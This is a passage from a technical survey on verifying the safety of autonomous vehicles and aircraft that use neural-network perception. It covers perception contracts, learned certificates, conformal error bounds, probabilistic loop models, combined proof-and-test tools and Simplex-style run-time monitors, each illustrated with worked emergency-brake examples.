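### Correcting perception while driving

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract while the car is driving. A contract lists the estimates that the network may produce in each true state, but the controller receives only the estimate. The method therefore reverses the contract to find all the true states that could have produced that estimate, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. For the emergency brake with an error of at most 3 metres, an estimate of 30 metres could mean any true distance from 27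 to 33. The controller would act on 27, which has the same effect as braking at 27 + *b*.

They prove that this method keeps the car safe if the contract always holds and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested it by simulating a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods.

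With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks' own estimates, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, but the result depended strongly on the steering method:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (aims at a point further along the lane) | 15 | 6 |
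| Stanley (uses the car's offset and angle) | 15 | 12 |
| Simple geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

According to the logs, the contract did not hold in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, because the true state was sometimes outside the set the method had calculated. All three steering methods used the same networks and contract, but they may have steered the car into different positions, or some may have worked better when the contract failed.

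On average, the corrected car took only 2.8% longer than a car with perfect perception to finish the 33 scenarios. Miao and colleagues chose five extreme kinds of weather, so the 45 failures cannot be used to estimate how often such a car would fail on the road.

The weak point is the contract, which Miao and colleagues did not prove. They obtained it by training another network on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to predict the possible true states. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires 100%. At this rate, a system that made ten estimates a second would violate the contract almost once a second, although most violations might be harmless.

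The method also handles missed obstacles poorly. In one of the paper's simulated images, the network failed to detect a car in bad weather. If the network can output "no vehicle" when a car is 20 metres ahead, a correct contract must include that possibility. The controller would then have to brake whenever the network output "no vehicle".

### Learned certificates

Proving a system safe with an invariant requires finding one first. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state in such a way that simple conditions on the numbers prove a property of the whole system. A barrier function *B* proves safety if

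- *B* is at most 0 in every starting state,
- *B* is above 0 in every unsafe state, and
- *B* never increases as the system moves.

If the function's value starts at or below 0, it can then never rise above 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases until the system gets there. To check either kind of function, a verifier only has to examine how its value changes from each state to the next. The verifier does not have to follow the system through hundreds of cycles, so approximation errors do not accumulate, and the proof holds for any length of time.

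Certificates are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, but a learner can propose them. A verifier then checks the conditions over all the states. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, a state where the condition fails, and the learner uses it to improve its proposal.

Suppose that a car brakes at 8 metres per second every second from a speed *v* of at most 20 metres per second, and that *d* is its distance from an obstacle. The learner looks for a barrier function of the form

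$$B=kv-d$$

*B* is positive whenever *d* is negative, as it should be, because the car has then hit the obstacle. While the car brakes, *B* changes at a rate of *v* − 8*k*. If the learner first tries *k* = 1.25, the verifier returns the counterexample *v* = 20, where *B* increases by 10 every second. If the learner then tries *k* = 2, *B* still increases by 4 every second at that speed. With *k* = 2.5, *B* does not increase at any speed up to 20, and the verifier accepts it.

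This certificate proves that the car stops in time if it starts to brake at least 50 metres away, which is twice the distance it needs. A learner that could also use *v*² might find *B* = *v*² − 16*d*, which stays constant during braking and proves that 25 metres is enough.

A sound verifier never accepts a false certificate, so the worst a poor learner can do is find an overcautious one or none at all. The conditions concern only distances and speeds, so the verifier can answer the kind of equivalence query that exact learning relies on. The learner's task is easier than in exact learning because any valid certificate will do.

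For a complicated system, the certificate can itself be a neural network, which the verifier then analyses together with the equations of motion. The developers of α,β-CROWN use their verifier this way, and they report, in the description published by Kaulen and colleagues, that a new method for ruling out cases can more than halve the running time for neural Lyapunov functions.

Astorga and colleagues used a similar loop to find their perception contracts. The learner proposed a rule that allowed all the safe estimates the network had made on a set of images. Gurobi, an optimisation program, then searched for an allowed estimate that would break the invariant. The resulting rules combine true and estimated positions in ways a person would be unlikely to think of. The learner's inaccuracy is harmless only if Gurobi's final check is complete, but because of rounding and approximation, Gurobi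 sometimes returned only false counterexamples, which the proposed rule already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted the rule in such cases, but acknowledged that they had not strictly proved it safe.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, combined a Lyapunov function with a perception contract for an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and is meant to stay within 3.6 metres of its planned path. They took the Lyapunov function from the design of a controller with perfect perception rather than learning it. Their algorithm divides the states into small cells and uses linear bounds to check that the function decreases in each cell for every position estimate the contract allows. If the check fails, the algorithm excludes some lighting conditions and builds a new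 contract for the rest. The remaining conditions can form part of the operational design domain. The contract is built from sampled images, so the proof's reliability depends on that sample.

### Dimension and the model of the world

Dividing the states into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten divisions per variable, 6 variables give a million cells and 12 give a trillion. Typical models of a car or a quadrotor have 10 to 15 differential equations, according to Fulton and colleagues. Linear bounds and learned certificates can reduce the work, but *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* considers barrier functions and reachability analysis hard to scale to systems with as many dimensions as a camera image.

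The proofs also depend on the model being right. Fulton and colleagues identify three common assumptions: that the system knows where the relevant objects are, to within some error; that the designer knows what every vehicle or person in the scene might do; and that the equations of motion are accurate. A perception contract covers only the first assumption.

The emergency brake shows how much the other two matter. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second, a car that starts braking 27 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 11 metres per second, or 41 kilometres per hour, even if the measurement is perfect. An engineer could use the lower braking figure in the proof, but this would raise the braking point to 42 + *b* metres, and the car would then brake too early on dry roads. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in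 time on a wet or dry road. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that obstacles are stationary and already in view.

Small details of the model can also change the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller would bring a pendulum into a set range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. They modelled the network as updating its output 20 times a second, as the benchmark specifies. The tool immrax can only analyse a network that updates its output continuously, and in that model the same controller violates the property.

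Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed the assumptions behind such results. In 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, they found 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees, and sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Share of assumptions |
|---|---|
| Modelling (how the model simplifies the system, and how accurate it is) | 53.8% |
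| External constraints (the environment, people, faults, outside tools) | 19.0% |
| Physical (starting states, timing, limits of the actuators) | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but many safety claims hold only from particular starting states. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind performance claims, even though perception errors can cause accidents. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, because most papers treated a network as just another part of the model.

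The low figure for perception does not prove that engineers ignore it. The assumptions were sorted by hand, and the survey warns that its search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification over studies of perception. Some papers may also have left out assumptions to save space. Still, anyone using a proof needs to know what it assumes about the sensors.

The survey describes a paper whose safety proof holds as long as no more than *k* of any *m* successive measurements are missing. A similar assumption for the emergency brake would limit how many cycles in a row the classifier can miss an obstacle, and engineers could test it against recorded encounters.

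## Using measured error rates in a safety proof

The safety proofs for a control loop with a camera assume a bound on perception error that engineers can measure but not prove. A bound measured on a sample holds for new cases only with some probability, so the proof's conclusion must include that probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors seen on calibration data into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers let a car approach an obstacle 999 times and record the largest error in its measured distance during each run. They take the 990th smallest of these errors as the bound. The largest error in a new run then has at least a 99% probability of being within this bound.

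The method makes one assumption, called exchangeability: every ordering of the 999 calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. The new run's error is therefore equally likely to take any place from 1st to 1,000th in the combined ranking. It is within the bound if it takes one of the first 990 places, which has a probability of 990/1,000. In general, with *N* calibration runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank

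$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Nothing in this argument depends on how the network works or on how its errors are distributed.

Runs drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, but successive images within a run are not, because the obstacle gets closer. A new run in snow is also not exchangeable with calibration runs on dry roads.

The 99% is an average over calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 runs, the bound will usually cover between 98.3% and 99.5% of new runs. Engineers who want to be about 97% confident of covering at least 99% of new runs can use the 995th smallest error as the bound instead. The 99% is also an average over all kinds of runs, so if 1% of runs take place at night, the bound could fail on every one of them.

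A proof about a whole run needs error bounds that hold at every time step. One way is to calculate a separate bound for each step and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. If 1% is divided equally among 50 steps, each step gets 0.02%. The formula gives a finite bound only if *N* + 1 is at least 1/α, so this requires at least 4,999 runs. With 4,999 runs, the bound for each step is the largest error seen at that step.

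Using the largest error in each run avoids the division, and 99 runs are enough for 1%. However, a single moment of poor perception then determines the bound for the whole run. A compromise is to divide each error by a typical error for its time step before taking the largest, which gives a bound that varies with time.

For a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the method needs at least 999,999 runs. The failure-free test of the emergency brake needed three million encounters for the same limit, but it gives 95% confidence, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. If the classifier missed the obstacle completely in even one of the 999,999 runs, the largest error would be infinite, and so would the bound. Conformal prediction therefore still requires extensive testing for rare errors.

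### Error bounds that vary with the state

Perception errors often depend more on where the machine is than on how much time has passed. Suppose the emergency brake's distance measurement is within 0.5 metres of the truth when the obstacle is less than 30 metres away, but can be off by 3 metres beyond that. With a single bound of 3 metres, the car in the earlier proof has to brake when the measured distance is 30 metres. With the smaller bound at close range, it can wait until the measured distance is 27.5 metres, because overestimates matter only when the true distance is 27 metres or less.

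In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) combine bounds of this kind with reachability analysis. They divide the possible states into box-shaped regions. For each region, they record each calibration run's largest error there and use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a bound. They split the permitted failure probability among the regions, so the probability that any bound fails during a run is at most the total.

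The reachability analysis then treats each region's bound as a worst case. If all the bounds hold throughout a run, the machine must stay inside the computed sets. If the probability that they all hold is at least 95%, the machine stays inside the sets with at least that probability. Using more regions gives tighter bounds but takes more computing, because the analysis has to follow each possibility separately when a computed set overlaps several regions.

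Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with a target of 95%. The first is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from an image. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to turn a corner. For each system, they simulated 4,000 runs, used half to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, and tested the bounds on the other half. The table compares bounds that vary with time and bounds that vary with the state.

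| | Mountain car: by time | Mountain car: by state | Racing car: by time | Racing car: by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 5.508 | 4.360 | 2.469 m² | 2.456 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 94.2% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Smallest proven distance from a wall | – | – | 19.8 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Computing time | 48 hours | 256 hours | 196 hours | 213 hours |

The mountain car's reachable sets shrank by 21%, but the analysis took five times as long. The reduction also depended on having enough regions, because with only two the sets were much larger than with time-based bounds. The racing car's sets hardly shrank, but the proven distance from the wall and the share of test runs within the bounds improved.

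The 95% guarantee applies to one run, which for the racing car lasts five seconds. The other 5% of runs may be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them. If the car took 100 corners and the runs were independent, the guaranteed probability that all of them were safe would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Lowering the permitted failure probability to 10⁻⁶ and dividing it equally among seven regions would take at least 6,999,999 calibration runs.

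The calibration runs must also come from the controller that engineers intend to use, because a different controller would take the car to different states.

### A probabilistic model of the loop

A safety proof based on an error bound has to cover every error within the bound at every moment, even if large errors are rare. An alternative is to model how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident. These frequencies usually come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class.

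*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

The analysis sorts positions into five classes and headings into three. The confusion matrices come from 11,108 images, and the network chose the right class for only about 60–70% of them. In 7,035 images the aircraft was heading roughly straight. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as turned to one side and 148 as turned to the other. When the aircraft in the model is heading straight, the controller therefore receives the right heading 67.5% of the time and the two wrong ones 30.4% and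 2.1% of the time.

The complete model is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. At each step, the model:

1. draws an estimated position and heading at random, with the probabilities for the true state,
2. gives the estimate to the controller, which chooses how to steer, and
3. calculates the aircraft's new position and heading.

PRISM, a program for analysing such models, adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in a violation. The model represents the network and camera only as a small table of numbers, so the size of the network makes no difference to the analysis. PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps. The analysis also showed that the aircraft would be less likely to leave the taxiway if the system discarded images on which the network was probably wrong.

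Accounting for uncertainty in the table was much harder. The tool that calculated confidence intervals for the result could not go beyond four steps in two hours. It also did not account for errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never reported a turn to the wrong side in the 2,101 images in which the aircraft had turned to one particular side. By the rule for failure-free tests, such an error could still occur in about one image in 700, which is far too often to ignore when the tolerable failure rate is one in a million.

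### Errors that persist from one frame to the next

The TaxiNet model draws a new error at every step, which treats the network's errors as independent given the aircraft's state. Real errors often persist because successive images are nearly identical.

The emergency brake shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier misses an obstacle in 10% of frames and that the car has six frames before it is too late to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all six is

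$$0.1^6=10^{-6}$$

which just meets the limit. If each miss repeats in the next frame with probability 0.9, it is

$$0.1\times0.9^5\approx0.059$$

or about 6%, which is 59,000 times the limit. The confusion matrix can be the same in both cases. The overall miss rate stays at 10% if a miss follows a correct frame about 1.1% of the time. In a more extreme case, the classifier would miss one obstacle in ten in every frame and never miss the others. The matrix would still be the same, but the car would fail to brake for 10% of obstacles.

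Extra frames also help much less when misses persist. If the probability that one miss is followed by another is 0.9, the car would need 111 frames to bring the probability of a miss in every frame below one in a million. At 30 frames a second that takes 3.7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 74 metres.

Engineers can add memory to the model by including the previous answer in the state and measuring how often a miss follows a miss. This would capture the repeat probability of 0.9 but not a class of obstacle that the classifier never detects. Conformal bounds on the largest error in a run avoid the problem because they treat the whole run as one case and require no assumptions about the frames within it.

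Errors often persist because the light is poor. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore use a separate confusion matrix for each condition.

A single matrix for all lighting conditions can understate the risk of repeated errors. If half of all journeys take place in the dark, the average error rate is 27.4%, which gives a probability of about 2.1% for three wrong headings in a row. With separate matrices, the probability is 9.8% in the dark and 0.07% in bright light, for an average of 4.9%. This calculation still assumes that errors are independent within each condition.

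Watson and colleagues analyse a journey as a sequence of such conditions, each lasting a fixed number of steps. For each one, they calculate a matrix *A*, which gives the probabilities of moving between safe states, and a list *b*, which gives the probability of an accident from each starting state. For one condition followed by another, the accident probabilities are

$$b_1+A_1b_2$$

The first term covers accidents in the first condition, and the second covers journeys that get through it safely but end in an accident later. Engineers can reuse these results for any sequence of conditions, and further rules bound the accident probability when nobody knows the sequence in advance.

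### Uncertainty in the measured rates

A confusion matrix contains estimates from a finite sample, so the true error probabilities may be higher. An interval model replaces each probability with a range. A program such as PRISM then calculates the highest accident probability possible for any values within these ranges and any outcomes of other uncertain steps. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, the true accident probability cannot be higher than this result.

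Peper, Miao and colleagues build such a model for the mountain car in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,073 cells and the errors in its estimated position into 11 classes, which gives 11,803 ranges. Each cell covers many slightly different states, so the model also allows every next cell the car could reach from anywhere in the current one.

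All the ranges must be right at once, so they share the permitted 5% probability of a mistake. Dividing that 5% among 11,803 ranges takes only about four times as many samples per cell as using all of it for one range, for the same upper limit on an error that never occurred in the samples. A bigger difficulty is that every cell needs its own samples, including cells that the car rarely visits.

An interval model accounts for sampling error but does not correct a wrong assumption about independence. Like the TaxiNet analysis, this model treats the conditions that affect each image as a fresh random draw at every step. If misses persist from one step to the next, the true accident rate can be well above the calculated limit, even when the intervals are narrow.

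### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using an upper bound on a classifier's error to calculate how much the classifier adds to a system's hazard rate. The hazard rate is how often a dangerous situation occurs, and it must not exceed the tolerable rate. This calculation would be more ambitious than usual practice for new conventional software, where engineers rarely calculate a failure probability.

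In their procedure, engineers train a classifier, test it in controlled experiments and calculate a bound on its error rate for new inputs, such as the bounds from PAC learning. If the bound is too high, they add training data and repeat the process. Once it is low enough, they carry it into the hazard analysis. For an emergency brake that meets different kinds of situation, the calculation could be

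$$\text{hazard rate}\ \le\ \sum_i (\text{encounters per hour in situation } i)\times(\text{bound on the miss rate in situation } i)$$

Kaindl and Kramer compare these separate rates to hardware failure rates, which may be higher at some temperatures than at others. They suggest that a classifier should decline to answer in situations for which it has no bound. Failures of the computer that runs the classifier add to the total.

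The proposal has no worked example, and Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds available in 2020 were too high by orders of magnitude. Even Göring and colleagues' best bound of 1.4% is still far above the brake's limit.

A second sensor can help. If a radar independently misses one obstacle in a thousand, a classifier that misses 1.4% gives a hazard rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 14 times the tolerable rate. A classifier that misses one in a thousand would meet the tolerable rate, and 3,000 encounters without a miss would support that figure. But the engineers would also have to show that the misses are independent, or at least that the classifier misses no more than one in a thousand of the obstacles that the radar misses. Showing the latter requires about 3,000 obstacles that the radar missed, and collecting those takes about three million encounters.

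Repeating the process until the bound is low enough also carries a risk. If each round has a 5% chance of accepting an inadequate classifier, ten independent rounds have about a 40% chance of accepting at least one, so engineers need to allow for the number of attempts. Kaindl and Kramer warn that adding difficult examples can make the training distribution differ from the test distribution.

### Combining proofs with tests

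Engineers can also test a whole system as a black box, without a model of how its parts work. They run it in *n* randomly chosen situations and count the failures, *k*. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit *p* on the failure probability with confidence *c*, by solving

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=1-c$$

Ten failures in 1,000 runs, for example, give an upper limit of about 1.7% with 95% confidence. With no failures, the formula reduces to the rule for failure-free tests. Errors may persist within a run, but the runs must be independent. The testers must also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the result looks good would make the limit too low.

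*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such tests with proofs about parts of the system. Their main example is an emergency brake with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough and the laser sensor's accuracy when there is no rain or snow, but offer no guarantee for the camera.

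The brake uses the median of the three measured distances. If two measurements are within a metre of the truth, for example, the median is too, however wrong the third one is, because the median is either one of the two accurate values or lies between them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof covers the 35% of situations in which both guarantees apply, so the tool has to simulate only the other 65%.

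After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing everything by simulation for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. With the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a better bound than eight hours without it.

In another example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The proof covers 53% of situations, so only the other 47% need simulation, and the same simulation time allows about 2.1 times as many runs on them. This lowered the upper limit on the probability of failure from 0.39% to 0.19%, with 99.9% confidence.

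The tool has rules for combining evidence about different parts. If the distance measurement is good enough with a probability of at least *p*₁, and the brakes work as expected with a probability of at least *p*₂, then both hold with a probability of at least

$$p_1+p_2-1$$

even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. Vin and colleagues simply assume 99% for the brakes, on the grounds that separate tests could establish it. The combined result can therefore never exceed 99%, however much simulation they do.

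If the evidence for each part has 99.9% confidence, the combined confidence is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Multiplying assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but the assumption makes almost no difference here. Without it, the two 0.1% chances of a mistake add up to at most 0.2%, which still leaves at least 99.8% confidence.

The more of a system's operation a proof covers, the less testing is needed. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 99.9% confidence takes 6.9 million test cases without a failure. If a proof covers 53% of operation, 3.2 million simulations are still needed for the rest. If it covered 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% could have a failure rate of one in a thousand, and 6,900 simulations of those situations would be enough. Engineers would also have to know that these situations make up no more than 0.1% of operation.

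These results apply only to the simulator. The camera in the braking example is simulated as the true distance plus a little random noise, without a neural network, so the 94.59% does not show how well the method would work with a real camera. The drone example suggests that writing the proofs need not be a major obstacle. The brake proofs took a long time to write by hand, while the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

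### What the final statement asserts

A proof that uses measured error rates might end with a statement such as: "With 95% confidence, the car stops in time in at least 99.9% of encounters." Peper and colleagues write such a guarantee as one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{the run is safe})\ge1-\beta\Big]\ge1-\alpha$$

In this example, β is 0.1% and α is 5%. The inner probability concerns future runs and means that at least 99.9% of encounters drawn from the stated distribution end safely. The statement does not apply to any particular encounter, so a car that meets a wheelchair user at night may have a much lower chance of stopping.

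The outer probability is over possible data samples. If engineers repeatedly collected new samples and reran the analysis, at least 95% of the samples would lead to a true statement. As with a failure-free test, this is not the probability that the particular statement they obtained is true. It also does not account for mistakes in the equations of motion or in the assumption that errors are independent.

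The methods differ in what their probabilities cover:

| Method | Probability over | Confidence over | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal bounds with reachability | Calibration runs and one new run together | Not separate | Runs exchangeable with the calibration runs, with correct equations of motion |
| Confusion-matrix model | Runs of the model | None, unless engineers add intervals | Images like those in the test set, with independent errors in each state |
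| Interval model | Runs of the system | Choice of training runs | The same environment, with independent errors in each state |
| ScenicProver | Simulated runs | Choice of simulated runs, and the confidence in each assumption | The simulator's mix of situations, if the sensor guarantees hold |

A complete statement must also specify the length of a run. A failure probability of 0.1% per encounter is 10⁻⁴ per hour for a car that meets an obstacle every ten hours, but 10⁻² per hour for one that meets ten obstacles an hour.

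### When conditions change

All these statements concern the distribution that produced the data, and the simplest response to a change in that distribution is to collect new data. In their mountain-car study, Geng and colleagues added blur to the images after training the network, and they describe this as a test under distribution shift. The calibration and test runs contained the same blur, so the study did not test whether the guarantee holds when conditions change after calibration. It shows that engineers can calculate a valid bound for a network in conditions it did not train on, provided they have runs from those conditions.

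Engineers can also allow for a limited shift in advance. If no kind of run is more than *r* times as common in operation as in calibration, the probability of exceeding a bound rises by at most a factor of *r*. Suppose fog becomes ten times as common and nothing else increases by a larger factor. To keep the failure probability at or below 1%, engineers have to calibrate for 0.1%, which takes at least 999 runs instead of 99. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, they would need about ten million runs instead of about one million. No value of *r* covers a kind of run that was missing from the calibration data.

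Peper and colleagues instead check whether an existing interval model fits a new environment. They collect runs there and count how often each error occurs in each cell. They start from a prior in which every combination of error probabilities is equally likely, and update it with these counts. For each cell, the updated distribution gives the probability that the true error rates lie within the old model's ranges. If the rates in every cell lie within these ranges, the old safety result also applies in the new environment.

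Wider error-rate ranges cover more environments, but PRISM then has to use worse error rates, which lowers the proven level of safety. More training data from the original environment narrows the ranges and raises that level, but the error rates in a new environment are then more likely to fall outside them.

Combining the cells' results is also difficult. Cells with few new runs get low probabilities even if nothing has changed, so in practice Peper and colleagues use the median across cells. In their tests, the median distinguished well between familiar and changed environments. But a high median means only that about half of the cells fit well, and the car might crash in one of the others. Their theorem requires the error rates in all cells to lie within the ranges simultaneously. If 100 cells each met this condition with an independent probability of 99%, the probability that all of them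 met it would be only 37%. To raise that to 95%, each cell's probability would have to be about 99.95%.

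## Run-time protection against classifier errors

Engineers can tolerate a classifier's mistakes if another part of the system intervenes when they occur. A run-time monitor checks a learned component during operation and triggers a fallback, such as a controlled stop, when the output looks untrustworthy. The system can then use an unverified network for most of its operation, but its safety depends on the monitor and the fallback.

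### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and co-workers developed this design for control software and named it Simplex. It combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still take over safely. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar arrangement for driverless cars. A learned "doer" proposes a movement, a "checker" examines it, and a selector either passes it on or switches to the fallback.

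Suppose, for illustration, that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 32 metres from a stationary obstacle. A learned controller proposes a command ten times a second. The fallback is full braking, which takes 0.2 seconds to take effect and then slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. From a speed *v*, the fallback needs a distance of

$$0.2v+\frac{v^2}{16}\text{ metres}$$

The controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. One cycle later, the car would be 29.99 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20.2 metres per second. The fallback would then need 29.54 metres to stop the car, so the switch allows the command. In the next cycle, the controller proposes the same acceleration. This would leave the car 27.96 metres from the obstacle at 20.4 metres per second, where the fallback would need 30.09 metres. The switch therefore rejects the command and starts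 the fallback immediately, and the car stops 0.45 metres from the obstacle.

To show that the design is safe, engineers have to prove four things:

1. From every state in a defined set of recoverable states, the fallback keeps the system safe.
2. The system starts in a recoverable state.
3. Every command that the switch allows leaves the system in a recoverable state at the next decision.
4. The switch always finishes its check and hands over control in time.

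Together, these conditions make recoverability an inductive invariant, like the one in the earlier braking proof. None of them concerns how the learned controller works, so the proof holds however badly the controller behaves. The fourth condition usually requires the switch and the fallback to run on separate or isolated hardware, where a crash in the network's software cannot stop them.

A shield is similar but gives the learned controller more freedom. It computes which commands would leave the system recoverable and lets the controller choose among them. In the first cycle of the example, a shield would allow any acceleration up to about 3.6 m/s². Shields are particularly useful for controllers that learn by trial and error, because they can also block dangerous commands during training.

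The proof assumes that the switch receives the correct distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same camera and classifier that the controller uses, and the classifier misses the obstacle, the switch will allow every command. Simplex therefore protects against bad driving decisions, but against bad perception only if the monitor can detect the classifier's mistakes.

Some machines also lack a simple fallback. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a railway system can go into a safe state when outputs are missing, but that stopping is not an option in aerospace.

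### How a monitor detects errors

The simplest monitor uses the classifier's own confidence. Most classifiers calculate a probability for each class, and a classifier with a reject option abstains when the highest probability is below a threshold. Khokhar and colleagues tested a threshold of 80%, along with monitors that use a second model to check the input. They left some kinds of attack and fault out of the training data so that the test would include unfamiliar cases. The table shows some of their results.

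| Task | Classifier | Monitor | Errors without monitor | Errors caught | Outputs rejected | Correct answers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Logistic regression | Confidence threshold | 24.5% | 93% | 62% | 63% |
| Network attacks | Random forest | Input check and threshold | 12.3% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Software errors | Random forest | Input check and threshold | 6.2% | 78% | 9% | 48% |
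| Control-system faults | Random forest | Input check | 12.6% | 99.8% | 13% | 0.4% |

The last result is close to ideal, because the monitor rejected nearly all the errors and almost nothing else. The same kind of monitor did much worse on the other two tasks. The confidence threshold was even less consistent. It caught most of logistic regression's errors on network attacks but rejected more than half of all outputs, and it caught none of the errors of a decision tree, which gave every answer a probability of 100%.

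A classifier's confidence is least reliable where training data are missing, as with the wall-following robot that was confidently wrong. Gu and Easwaran propose a separate check for such inputs. They imagine points spread evenly over all possible sensor readings and build a decision tree that separates these points from the training examples. The tree divides the possible readings into boxes, and a box with few training examples for its size gets a low score. The method does not need to generate the imaginary points, because the number in each box is proportional to the box's size. If a new reading falls into a low-scoring box, a conventional controller or a person takes over. In their experiments, models made more errors on average in low-scoring boxes. However, a model can still make errors in a box with many training examples, and it does not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong.

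Other monitors check whether an output is physically possible. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, the measured distance should fall by 2 metres every tenth of a second. An obstacle that vanishes from one image to the next is probably still there. Such checks can detect intermittent errors, but they cannot reveal an obstacle that the classifier never detects. A second sensor can reveal such an obstacle if it detects it without relying on the classifier.

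A monitor can also combine several signals. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) present SPROUT, a monitor that calculates several measures of uncertainty and uses another learned model to decide whether to reject the classifier's output. For images, they trained this model on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. With AlexNet on photographs of food, undetected errors fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The monitor caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, but only a small share on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions. It also made image classification about five times slower, which matters in a car that must decide within a tenth of a second.

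### Forecasting whether the machine will stay safe

A monitor can forecast whether the machine is heading for an unsafe state instead of checking a single output. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) does this from recent camera images, without equations of motion. Some of its networks predict safety directly. Others forecast a compressed version of future images, and an evaluator then checks whether the result shows a safe state.

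They tested eight such predictors on a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track. The most important error is predicting that the car will be safe when it will not be. The lowest rate of this error among the predictors was 17% of unsafe cases when forecasting 60 frames ahead, 24% at 120 frames and 34% at 180. Forecasting further ahead gives the fallback more time to act, but the forecast is less reliable.

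Mao and colleagues also calibrated the predicted probabilities, so that the car should stay safe in about 90% of the cases where the forecast is 90%. Conformal prediction gave a bound on the remaining calibration error, which averaged about 9 percentage points for the racing car. The forecasts are therefore accurate enough to tell a risky moment from a fairly safe one, but not to distinguish a 1% chance of an accident from one in a million.

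The evaluator also made errors. It called 0.4% of unsafe situations safe when it received ordinary images, but 53% when it received forecast images that differed strongly from its training data. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adapting the evaluator to each image as it arrived. Their method makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the evaluator so that its answers for the copies become more consistent and confident. This requires no labels, but it does not ensure that the evaluator becomes more confident in the right answer.

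### How many errors a monitor must catch

In the emergency brake example, the car may fail to brake for at most one obstacle in a million. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of obstacles and the monitor catches a share *c* of these misses in time for the fallback to work. The requirement is then

$$0.01\times(1-c)\le10^{-6},\quad\text{so}\quad c\ge99.99\%$$

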